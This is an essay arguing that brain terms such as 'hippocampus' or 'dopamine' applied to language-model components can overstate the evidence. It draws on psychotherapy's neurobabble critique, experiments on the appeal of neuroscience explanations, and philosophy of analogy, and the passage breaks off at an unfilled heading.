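# Neurobabble in AI interpretability: brain terms for model components and the evidence behind them

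## The critique of neurobabble, and the parts of a language model

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These are artificial neural networks, very large arrays of numbers that training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. Researchers often name what they find inside these networks after parts of the brain. "Neuron" is the oldest of these borrowed words, and more recent papers describe dopamine neurons, lobes, a language network and a global workspace. Such a name may summarise the evidence fairly or suggest a mechanism that no experiment has shown, and readers cannot tell which from the name alone.

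Psychotherapy has the same problem, and its critics call it neurobabble. The word means neuroscience vocabulary that someone uses to support a claim without having shown the mechanism it implies. In *How to Spot Hype in the Field of Psychotherapy*, the clinical psychologists Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld (2018) list it among 19 signs that someone is overselling a treatment. There were at least 600 brands of psychotherapy, most of them never tested in a controlled trial, and therapists had little to help them decide which untested ones to distrust. Thirteen of the signs concern promotion, such as a guru, a certificate or a guarantee of satisfaction. The other six concern research, such as a comparison group so weak that almost any treatment would beat it.

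Neurobabble is item 9 on Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld's checklist, among the signs of promotion. They thought several items might also help to spot hype in social psychology or neuroscience. They did not write about AI, and applying their critique to it requires a separate argument, which has its own weak points.

### Item 9

The item is about a page long and describes advocates who "liberally use" neurobabble and naive biological reductionism, often with brightly coloured pictures of the brain. Naive biological reductionism means treating a biological description as the real or sufficient explanation of something psychological, without showing how the two levels connect. The item combines several complaints, and only one of them may apply to a given treatment.

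Part of the critique is about terms such as "reptilian brain", "neuroplasticity", "hemispheric synchronization" and "right brain attachment", especially when they are no longer used in their original senses. Neuroplasticity is a respectable term for the nervous system's capacity to change with experience. But all learning changes the brain somehow, so a therapist who says that a method works through neuroplasticity has not said how it differs from any other learning, such as piano lessons. Meichenbaum (2023), in *On Hype in the Field of Psychotherapy*, calls the label "neuroscience-informed" pure hype because it fits every treatment.

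Even when a therapist uses every term correctly, a "vast gulf" remains between the neural and psychological levels of analysis. If an exercise alters activity in some circuit, its effect on a person's fear of dogs is unknown until someone works out the steps in between. For this reason, Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld judged most "brain-based therapies" unready for patients.

Daniel Amen, a psychiatrist who often appeared on American public television, argued that one group of people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder shows a "ring of fire" on brain scans, a pattern of marked overactivity in several regions at once. Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld call the evidence for the pattern feeble. They object to drawing a strong claim from weak or ambiguous data, though the scans themselves are real.

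### An explanation ahead of its effect

The longest example in item 9 concerns eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recalls a traumatic memory while following the therapist's moving fingers with their eyes. Francine Shapiro, who devised the therapy, had suggested that these movements mimic those of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Stickgold (2002), in *EMDR*, developed this suggestion into a neurobiological model. In the model, the alternating stimuli keep redirecting the patient's attention, which puts the brain into a state similar to REM sleep. The cortex can then absorb the traumatic memory into its general networks of knowledge. This weakens the hippocampus-dependent memory of the episode and, with it, the amygdala-dependent fear. The example is at the respectable end of neurobabble because Stickgold reviewed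 data in favour of the model and proposed ways to test it.

Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld wrote that the explanation "may or may not be correct" but was premature, because researchers were still arguing over whether the eye movements contribute anything to the therapy. They cite a rule they call Hyman's maxim, after the psychologist Ray Hyman, that one should verify that something works before trying to explain how. *History and Hyman's Maxim* (Loxton, 2015) gives an earlier wording from debates over paranormal claims, in which Hyman advised against explaining anything "until you are sure there is something to be explained".

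Applying the maxim to EMDR takes some care, because the therapy could help patients even if the eye movements did nothing. The evidence that the therapy as a whole beats no treatment is fairly secure. Simpson, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and cost‐effectiveness of eye movement desensitization and reprocessing*, pooled randomised trials and found EMDR better than a waiting list or usual care, and not significantly different from trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy. Most of the newer trials were small, and all but one had a moderate or high risk of bias. Bandelow (2026), in *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, applies a harder test by counting only trials with an active control, such as the same number of supportive conversations without any special technique. He finds no significant advantage for EMDR in those trials and does not recommend it, though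 he notes that other guidelines do.

Stickgold's model holds only if the eye movements, or some other alternating stimulus, contribute to the therapy's effect. The main evidence that they do comes from Lee and Cuijpers's *A meta-analysis of the contribution of eye movements in processing emotional memories*, which found a moderate added benefit in treatment studies (0.41 standard deviations) and a larger one in laboratory studies (0.74). Susanty, Sijbrandij and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Eye Movement Desensitization for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Indonesia*, object that most of the studies behind the treatment figure were of low quality. In their own trial, they randomly assigned 91 patients to sessions of recalling the trauma with or without eye movements. Both groups improved, and they did not differ significantly at any assessment up to three months later. The trial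 had fewer than the 110 patients its designers wanted, and about a quarter of the patients missed the last assessment, so it could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

Susanty and colleagues describe an earlier trial that is harder to reconcile with Stickgold's explanation. Among 139 patients, following a moving hand worked no better than looking at a still one, which does not keep redirecting attention. Both worked better than recalling the memory with no hand to look at. The explanation with the most experimental support is a psychological one, that recalling a memory and tracking an object compete for the same limited working memory, which leaves the memory less vivid. Much of that support comes from healthy volunteers.

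Folch‐Sanchez, Blithikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling eye movement desensitization and reprocessing mechanisms of action*, still describe the therapeutic mechanism of the eye movements as unclear. Bandelow goes further and dismisses theories of the mechanism as "pseudo-scientific narratives". But his review is incomplete. He writes that only two studies have compared EMDR with and without eye movements, while Susanty and colleagues describe several more. "Premature" seems more accurate than "pseudo-scientific", since more than two decades after Stickgold's paper, nobody has firmly established that the eye movements make the contribution his model explains.

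The rest of the checklist is similarly cautious. Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld call it provisional and ask readers for corrections, and Meichenbaum's 2023 version has 21 items, with neurobabble moved to number 14. They set no score above which a therapy counts as hype, and say only that more warning signs should cause more concern. Therapies that work can also show these signs, including neurobabble. Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld apply the checklist to well-supported treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, because advocates have at times oversold those too. They also leave therapists free to invent and discuss untested methods, provided the therapists are open about how little evidence there is.

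### Neurocentrism, and the brain that "lights up"

In *Neurocentrism*, Lilienfeld, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) had already made a broader case against seeing the nervous system as inherently the best level at which to understand and treat psychological problems, a habit they call neurocentrism. They "wholeheartedly endorse" what they call constitutive reductionism, the view that the mind is what the central nervous system does. They object to eliminative reductionism, which holds that talk of thoughts, motives and emotions will become superfluous once scientists have mapped the brain.

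Their main counterexample, taken from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a traffic jam. A jam consists only of vehicles, drivers, roads and lights, but it lies in how they interact, so nobody will find it by searching the inside of a taxi. The best level to study therefore depends on the question. Someone developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease should look at the brain, while someone trying to reduce racial prejudice will learn more from psychology and culture.

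*Neurocentrism* also warns against inferring a cause from a cure. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a shortage of aspirin in the brain does not cause them. It also lists therapies promoted in brain language, such as Brain Gym, an educational programme in which people massage "brain buttons" on the body, supposedly to send more blood to the brain. None of the listed therapies had a published controlled trial to support it. Even so, *Neurocentrism* again concludes only that the claims are premature and promise too much, and it allows that some of the methods may turn out to work.

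A companion piece from the same year deals with single phrases. Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty psychological and psychiatric terms to avoid*, give four reasons against saying that a brain region "lights up":

- Researchers add the bright colours themselves.
- The scanner tracks oxygen uptake, which is at best an indirect proxy for neural activity.
- The picture nearly always shows one experimental condition minus another, so it does not give the raw level of activity in either.
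- A region that looks active may be undergoing inhibition.

They object to "God spot" because religious experience engages many brain regions, and to "pleasure molecule" as a nickname for dopamine because it is far too simple. They would reserve "neural signature" for a pattern with nearly perfect sensitivity and specificity, one that appears in almost everyone who has the condition and almost nobody who lacks it. They write that neuroscience is not remotely close to finding such a signature for any psychological disorder or trait.

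The checklist also includes psychobabble (item 8), psychological wording that sounds scientific but has little or no content, such as "inner child" or "closure". Simard and Celiberti (2021), who reviewed the checklist for an autism charity, defined both words the same way, but neurobabble often consists of terms that have an exact meaning in neuroscience and lose it in clinical use. AI researchers borrow from psychology as well as neuroscience. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose psychological rather than neural terms for patterns inside a model, and cautioned that the mechanisms may be quite unlike the brain's emotional circuitry.

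### What there is to name inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a given position and adds the result back to it, so the vector acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each candidate token.

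A layer has two parts. One consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In "Marie locked the drawer because she", a head can move information from the position of "Marie" to the position of "she". The head computes a weight for each earlier position, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

The other part works on each position separately and contains the feedforward units, usually thousands of them per layer. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies the incoming vector *x* by its own weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f* that flattens most negative values. The result, *a* = *f*(*w*·*x* + *b*), is the unit's activation for that input. The unit then adds its own output vector, scaled by *a*, to the residual stream. Many papers call such a unit a neuron, but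 others use the word for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Training fixes the weights, but the model computes new activations for each input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is far smaller than current models, and researchers still study it because its size is manageable. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 feedforward units, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

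Attention lets a transformer draw directly, at later positions, on what it computed at earlier ones, which Sofroniew and colleagues say biological recurrent networks cannot do. A transformer can therefore keep track of a character's mood through a long conversation without any activity that persists the way a mood might in a person. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a persistent emotional state in the model and did not find evidence of one.

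### The tools

To test whether activations carry some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether a text is in French or whether a statement is true. The probe is often just a direction in the residual stream, and its output is how far the current vector points in that direction. To find a direction for each of 171 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with that emotion. They recorded the residual stream as the model processed the stories, averaged the recordings for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

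Directions like these can reflect incidental wording, so the researchers also tested prompts in which almost only a number changed. In one, a user says they took some amount of Tylenol for back pain. The readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, which suggests that the probes responded to the sentence's meaning rather than its vocabulary.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the network. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the residual stream while the network runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength.

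Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it chose between pairs of activities, and scored its preferences on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

Designers build heads and units into a model, but these may not be the parts most worth naming. Researchers can instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. A researcher then labels a feature by interpreting the texts on which it is strongest, since the SAE doesn't produce labels.

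### The same complaints about a network

Researchers choose the brain terms when they name what these tools find, and item 9 applies from that point. Suppose a team finds a group of units that are active when a model recalls facts, and calls it the model's hippocampus. In neuroscience, the hippocampus helps to form new memories of events, and people who lose it can keep many of their old ones. If the team hasn't tested for anything like this in the model, it is using the term without its neuroscientific meaning, as a brochure does with "neuroplasticity". The team could have reported the same finding as "units active during factual recall".

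For a neural network, naive reductionism means explaining the whole model's behaviour by one named component. If ablating a single unit makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, that unit contributes to refusal. But refusal also depends on the attention heads that carry the request forward, the layers that represent it as dangerous, and whatever turns the result into a polite sentence. "The model refuses because of its refusal neuron" attributes to one unit what many components produce together. As with the mind and the brain, we can accept that the behaviour consists entirely of activations and weights, but how these particular activations produce it remains an open question.

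A heat map of activations by layer is the counterpart of the coloured brain scan. Like a scan, it often shows the difference between two sets of inputs, and changing the comparison set can move the bright patch. A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers in one collection of texts is far from being a signature of dishonesty, which would have to hold on other kinds of text and give few false alarms. Steering can lead to the aspirin mistake of inferring a cause from a remedy. If adding a vector makes a model more cautious, it does not follow that the model's ordinary caution comes from that vector, or that a reckless model lacks it.

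Hyman's maxim applies to language models almost unchanged. Before explaining why a network would develop a counterpart of some brain structure, researchers have to show that the component does what it is named for, that removing it has a larger effect than removing a random component of the same size, and that the result holds on a new set of prompts.

In other respects, the critique fits language models poorly. Neuroscientists cannot record every cell in a human brain, let alone delete one and put it back, but researchers who have a network's weights can record every activation exactly, rerun the same input as often as they like, and alter any part of the computation. One objection to "lights up", that the measurement is only a proxy, therefore does not apply, because the network computes with the activations themselves. The standard of proof should also be higher, since a missing experiment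 in interpretability is seldom an impossible one, although with a commercial model whose weights are private, often only the company can run it. Complete access still does not close the gap between levels, because a full record of billions of numbers can leave a researcher no closer to explaining why the model gave the answer it did.

The items about gurus and certificates also barely apply here, because no patient is being sold a cure. The likelier harm is misplaced trust, for example in a safety monitor that watches one component because its name suggests that it governs honesty. Both this worry and item 9 depend on the assumption that brain words sway readers, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

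Brain terms also need more justification when applied to a language model than to a person. A therapist who talks loosely about the amygdala is at least referring to something the patient has, but a language model has no amygdala, lobes or dopamine. A brain term applied to a model therefore always involves a comparison, and someone has to establish that comparison before the term can explain anything.

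## Do neuroscience words make weak explanations more convincing?

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues published an experiment on whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying. Participants read about real psychological findings, each followed by an explanation that they rated from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

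Weisberg's team also wrote a version of each explanation with neuroscience added. For the curse of knowledge, they added a claim that brain scans had traced the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. Knowing where in the brain the effect occurs does not explain why people make this mistake.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts', and it made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

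The materials had a flaw that might have produced the result even if readers had no special respect for neuroscience. Inserting the neuroscience in the middle of an explanation moved the circular part into its own sentence, where readers could more easily miss that it repeated the finding. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) removed this flaw by putting the irrelevant neuroscience at the end and leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged.

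The effect persisted. In their first experiment, with 91 students, the extra sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. Good explanations were rated only 0.70 points higher than circular ones, so an irrelevant remark about the brain raised ratings about as much as an actual reason did. The remark raised ratings for both good and circular explanations, whereas Weisberg's novices had given higher ratings only to the circular ones. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible in this experiment or the three that followed.

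### Pictures add little

Much of the early worry was about brain scans rather than words. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities engage the temporal lobe. The students rated an article's reasoning as sounder when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture.

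A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally complex coloured map of brain activation that looked less like a brain. The brain image was again more convincing, but the reported statistic (*t* = 1.85) would not reach the usual two-sided threshold for significance. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were small to moderate (0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 in standardised units).

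Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) set out to build on the third experiment, which had the largest effect, but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated it ten times, as reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, with 1,971 people in all, including online workers, undergraduates, high school students and members of the public. When they pooled these results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

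Michael and colleagues also repeated Weisberg's experiment on bad explanations five times, with about 800 online participants, to check whether readers had grown wary of neuroscience since 2008. When they pooled their results with the original, the neuroscience wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57, so the words still influenced readers. They suggest that the pictures did little because the article was already about neuroscience, and its text may have swayed readers before they looked at the image. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested pictures alongside brain text more directly. Adding a scan to the irrelevant sentence raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

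### More satisfying, but hardly more convincing

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants, excluding experts. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations by 0.25 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, the average rating of the neuroscience version would be higher than about 60% of the ratings of the plain version. Neuroscience text had a stronger effect than images. They found signs of publication bias, and the results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight negative effect to a large positive one.

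The effect also depended on what researchers asked. It averaged 0.28 when they asked how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well readers felt they understood it, but only 0.09 when they asked whether readers agreed with the claim or found it convincing. This suggests that neuroscience mostly changes how an explanation feels, though 11 of the 18 experiments in the second group were Michael and colleagues' brain-image studies and the one they replicated. The lower average may therefore reflect the weak effect of pictures as much as the difference between satisfaction and belief. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, which is another reason to treat it as tentative.

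They also say the effect is limited to poor explanations, citing Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, although that team found it for good explanations too. Later evidence on this point is mixed. Julia Fischer, one of Väth's co-authors, ran a version of the curse-of-knowledge test in her lectures at the University of Göttingen for more than a decade. Each student rated one explanation from −2 to +2. Among 887 biology and biochemistry students, the neuroscience sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the rating of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. The test used a single item, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

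Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study with 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and the team found no reliable sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They had planned for 1,000 participants, so they could have missed such a difference.

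Bennett and McLaughlin conclude that expertise protects readers only within their own field, since scientists from other disciplines still show the effect. Most readers of interpretability papers are technically trained, but that may not protect them, because a machine-learning researcher may know exactly what an attention head computes and have only a layperson's knowledge of the hippocampus.

### Why would an irrelevant sentence help?

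Neuroscience makes explanations more convincing partly because it makes them longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested 322 participants and found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently, so length cannot account for the whole effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding irrelevant social science of comparable length. Explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.31 points higher than those with social science, which were not rated significantly higher than explanations with nothing added.

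The prestige of the "hard" sciences does not seem to explain why neuroscience is persuasive. In two further experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replaced the brain sentence with one from fields such as genetics, physics or mathematics. In the explanation of the curse of knowledge, for example, the new sentence linked self-knowledge to epigenetic changes in the structure of DNA. Students rated explanations with neuroscience 0.33 and 0.36 points higher than those with other hard sciences. The hard sciences had no consistent advantage over social science, even though students admired the natural sciences much more than the social sciences. The researchers concluded that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, and so regard neuroscience as the proper science for explaining thought.

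People may instead prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, whatever the science. Ammerman, in *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, describes work from 2016 by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor at the University of Pennsylvania. They found this preference in several sciences, even when the more fundamental detail was irrelevant. Fernandez-Duque's results do not rule this out, because neuroscience is the next level down from psychology, while a sentence about DNA skips a level and a sentence about stochastic processes is not about the parts of a person. Readers may have found the brain sentence more relevant, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concede that relevance can reasonably count as part of an argument's quality.

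The accounts have different implications for interpretability. If people give the brain special status as the source of the mind, the word "hippocampus" could make a claim about a language model more appealing, at least to readers who already think of the model as mind-like. If people like any reference to smaller parts, "unit 2,107 in layer 9" might work just as well, and replacing brain terms with engineering terms would remove little of the effect.

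A name alone may make an explanation more convincing. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018), Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor note earlier evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained. A team that finds some units active during factual recall and calls them "the recall module" has added such a label without mentioning the brain.

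### Wording about AI

No experiment appears to have varied brain terms in a description of an AI model and measured what readers then believed. The closest test, by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied human-like language in general. American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. For example, participants read either that nobody understands how the models "think" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

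The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure how much better the data fit the hypothesis of no effect than the hypothesis of an effect. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and one was inconclusive. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, with seven outcomes favouring no effect, five inconclusive, and one, on whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favouring an effect. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no overall effect of wording on how people judged AI products. One tested human-like descriptions, and the other tested calling a car's AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable".

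To check that a single reading session could change people's views, the team gave another 97 participants articles warning of catastrophe from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less faith in safety testing. The warnings produced no clear change on the other outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, which such articles would be expected to affect. Some of the questions may therefore have been poor at detecting change, so a null result on them is weaker evidence that the wording has no effect. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording's effect may be too small to detect with 815 participants, or may build up with repeated exposure.

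Their result bears only indirectly on brain terms. They measured general opinions about AI, whereas in psychology irrelevant neuroscience seems to affect how satisfying an explanation feels more than what people believe. They neither asked participants to judge an explanation nor varied its quality. The psychology experiments did test explanations, but of human behaviour, where terms like "frontal lobes" can apply literally. The concern behind Meichenbaum and Lilienfeld's checklist item therefore has some experimental support for explanations of people, but it hasn't been tested for interpretability reports.

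Researchers could readily test this by having participants read a short report about units in a language model that are active when it recalls facts. One version would present only that activity as evidence. Another would add that ablating the units impairs recall more than ablating random units, and that this result was repeated on new prompts. Each version would come in three wordings of equal length, calling the units the model's "hippocampus", its "recall module" or simply "units active during factual recall". Comparing the first two wordings would separate the effect of the brain term from the effect of having any name. Each participant should read only one report, because people seldom see the same finding described in two ways, and side-by-side comparison tends to enlarge the effect.

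Besides rating the explanation, participants should say what they expect of the model. Researchers could ask whether removing the units would stop the model from learning new facts while leaving old ones intact, as damage to a human hippocampus can. Nothing in the report would support that prediction, so if more readers of the "hippocampus" version made it, the name would have misled them. Researchers could ask whether participants would trust a safety monitor that watched only these units. It would also be worth checking how well participants understood the reported experiment, since a familiar brain term might help readers follow a sound result.

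The study would need about 250 readers for each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between them. For a difference of 0.09, it would need about 1,900 per wording, which is feasible with members of the public but probably not with interpretability researchers.

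## When a comparison with the brain is justified

An irrelevant brain term can make an explanation more appealing, but a brain term in an interpretability paper may be relevant, and even correct, depending on the comparison behind it. Philosophers of science have long studied when a similarity between two systems supports a conclusion about one of them, and AI researchers have warned each other about suggestive names since the 1970s.

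### Shared, different and unchecked properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how Benjamin Franklin compared lightning with laboratory electricity. In 1749 he listed twelve properties they had in common, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the noise. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity. Franklin did not know whether it would also attract lightning, but he thought it probable and called for an experiment to find out.

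The philosopher Mary Hesse's influential 1966 account of scientific analogy set out such comparisons as a table with one column for each system. The properties that both systems have are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the familiar system that nobody has yet checked in the other, such as the attraction to points before anyone had tested it on lightning. (The three terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.) Researchers can learn something new from the neutral analogy, but a name can also mislead readers into assuming that the unchecked properties carry over.

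An analogy can be weak even when it rests on many similarities. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore required a causal connection, in the familiar system, between the shared properties and the property the researcher wants to infer. She also required that the known differences include no essential property of the familiar system.

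Her causal condition is too strict as a general rule, since Franklin made a good prediction without knowing why points attract electricity. But it suits many brain terms, because researchers often use them to make a role claim, which is a claim that a component does the same job in the network as its namesake does in the brain. A job consists of causes and effects, so similarities that play no part in it don't support the claim.

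Which differences are essential depends on what the researchers claim. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Language models run on computer chips, but this is no objection to a claim that a model and a brain region follow the same procedure. A difference in procedure would be a serious objection, though the two might still solve the same problem.

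### Relations between parts

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) studied how people interpret analogies. She distinguished attributes, which belong to a single object, from relations, which hold between objects. When people hear that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

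People do not carry over every relation either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner argued that this is because mass belongs to a connected system of relations, along with distance, attraction and orbit. If the planet were more massive, for example, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. She called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

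She called a match in attributes alone a "mere appearance match", as when someone remarks that a sunflower looks like the sun. Such matches can be appealing, but their "explanatory power is sharply limited". The resemblance between a group of units in a network's middle layers and a structure deep in the brain is roughly of this kind. It would be more informative if researchers found that the units receive the same kind of information as the brain structure, transform it in the same way and have the same effect on what happens next.

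Gentner's theory describes how people interpret an analogy, which she separates from whether they should accept its conclusions. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge an analogy to be sounder when the two things compared share a connected system of relations. A detailed comparison between a network component and a brain region could therefore seem sound even if no one has tested any of the relations in it.

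### Filler terms and wishful names

The philosopher Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that an explanation of a mechanism has to describe its real parts, what they do and how they are organised. A model that only produces the right outputs does not meet this standard. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but that is not how most people multiply. Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe a mechanism that might produce the behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the one that does.

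Scientists who have only a partial description of a mechanism sometimes cover the gaps with what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit". These terms indicate that a part does something without specifying what. They are harmless when researchers acknowledge them as placeholders or can replace them with something well understood, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. They become a problem when people forget that they are provisional, which leaves "only an illusion of understanding".

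Craver was writing about neuroscience, so a brain term can leave a process unexplained even when it is applied to the brain. Saying that the hippocampus and a group of units in a model both encode memories makes the two look alike, but "encode" may stand for a different process in each, or for one that nobody has worked out in either.

Within AI, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their code does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what he needed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

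The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents happiness as a state of mind by linking a node labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. When he renamed the second node G1073, the program seemed to contain much less knowledge about happiness, although it would run exactly as before. The test works just as well on a brain term, because renaming a component doesn't change the network.

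Mitchell finds the habit widespread in modern AI, including in benchmarks named after the ability researchers hope to measure. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call a similar habit "suggestive definitions". A researcher coins a technical term with an existing colloquial meaning, and its connotations enter the paper without argument. Their examples include "thought vectors" and a "consciousness prior". Once such a term has a technical definition, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it. Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to abolish this language, since a properly qualified comparison can convey a useful source of inspiration.

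The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre argued in 2024 that AI researchers have come to describe computers as brains with psychological properties, while brain scientists have come to describe brains as biological computers. When fields borrow terms from each other in this way, readers can easily mistake the shared vocabulary for evidence that the two systems are alike. For example, computing took the word "memory" from people, and brain scientists then took "storage" and "retrieval" from computing to describe memory in brains. A paper that treats storage and retrieval in a language model as a sign that the model resembles a brain may only be matching one computer metaphor with another.

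### Five questions

These ideas, together with Hyman's maxim that one should establish an effect before explaining it, lead to five questions about any brain term in an interpretability paper:

1. Does the finding survive controls?
2. Which properties does the comparison map from the brain to the network, and which are known to differ?
3. Did the researchers test each mapped property, by intervention where it is causal?
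4. Does the brain term yield a prediction that a plain description would not, and that could fail?
5. Do the title and abstract claim more than the tests show?

The first question applies Hyman's maxim. The second uses Hesse's table, with Gentner's warning that relations matter more than attributes. The table includes differences as well as similarities, so a paper that lists only similarities is incomplete.

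Observation is enough to support a claim that some units are active during factual recall, but a claim that they perform the recall needs an intervention such as ablation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability research, similarly divides the field's methods into observing a network and altering it to investigate causes.

The fourth question combines McDermott's renaming test with the neutral analogy. If "unit G0034" or a plain description would have led to all the same experiments, the brain term has added nothing to the science so far, though it may be harmless. The term has been useful if it led the team to check a property that they otherwise had no reason to check and that the network might have lacked. "The network will process information", for example, doesn't meet this standard because any network does that.

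The fifth question is whether the term is proportionate to the evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on research into misbehaving AI models, includes a checklist that asks researchers to state whether the evidence for each headline claim is behavioural, functional or causal. It advises them to define words such as "deception" by observable criteria, and to avoid the language of intent unless they have causal evidence. A team could treat "hippocampus" or "dopamine" in the same way. Titles and abstracts need particular care because many people read nothing else and will miss any caveats in the body of the paper.

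A paper can still be good if the answer to one question is no. If an experiment is excellent but poorly named, changing the name fixes the problem.

### An invented "hippocampus head"

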